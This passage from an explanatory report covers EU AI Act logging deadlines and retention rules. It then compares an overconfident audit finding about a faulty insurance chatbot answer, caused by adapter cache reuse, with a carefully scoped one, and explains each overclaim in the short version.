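As of late 2026, the duty doesn't yet apply. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. These replace the date of 2 August 2026 that Chaturvedi and colleagues give. A system already in service before its start date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of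 2 August 2030.

The hail assistant may never be covered, because the insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A chatbot that answers questions about home policies probably falls outside those uses.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers of covered systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have a similar duty. A short log kept for six months could therefore satisfy the retention rule and still be useless in this dispute.

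Technical standards may add detail. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Meanwhile, the insurer can use its supplier contracts and its own engineering rules to require the fields.

### Two versions of the finding

A search of the cache records finds 63 other budget customers whose answers used state from adapter A. An overconfident auditor might write:

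The auditor verified that the model's signature was valid and that the logs were complete and tamper-proof. A cache error caused the wrong answer and affected 63 other customers. Every other part of the system worked correctly.

A finding that states its limits is longer:

> The evidence contradicts the insurer's claim that model M with adapter B produced the answer of 3 November at 11:20 from the declared inputs alone. In a replay of the declared configuration, the answer's first word had a chance of about one in three million. The server's record shows that 640 of the 702 input tokens used state reused from adapter A. Replaying the request with that state reproduces the answer, but so does using adapter A for the whole request. The reused state is the more likely cause, and a signed record of the adapter in use would have settled the question. The base model's files matched the developer's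 manifest at 08:00, and signed receipts confirm the input tokens, software build and worker. A sample of 300 requests found no fault in the weights, activations or sampling rules, but could have missed one affecting up to about 1.7% of requests, or more if it was harder to detect. Nobody recorded the other requests in the batch. At least 63 other budget customers received answers that used adapter A's state, and the auditor has not checked whether those answers were wrong. The server has no record of three of that day's 4,212 questions.

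"The integrity of the AI system" has no clear meaning, so the longer version specifies one claim about one answer. It also gives the time and scope of the file check. The statement that the signature is valid is true in both versions, but putting it first suggests that the system was sound, when the fault had nothing to do with the files.

The logs were incomplete because three questions are missing. Calling them "tamper-proof" is also wrong, since a hash chain can help reveal changes but can't prevent them.

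In the short version, the cache is presented as the proven cause, although two explanations fit the replays. The longer version includes which explanation is more likely and which record would have decided between them, so the insurer has something specific to fix. Similarly, the 63 customers are the ones the auditor could find. Some of their answers may have been correct despite the reused state, and the three missing requests may include another affected customer.

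The statement that "every other part of the system worked correctly" is the hardest to defend. A lack of evidence about the batch doesn't show that nothing went wrong, and a sample of other requests doesn't prove that this one was processed correctly.

Neither version addresses whether the insurer has to pay for the roof. As Zhao notes, a verdict on a stated claim doesn't determine who is legally liable.
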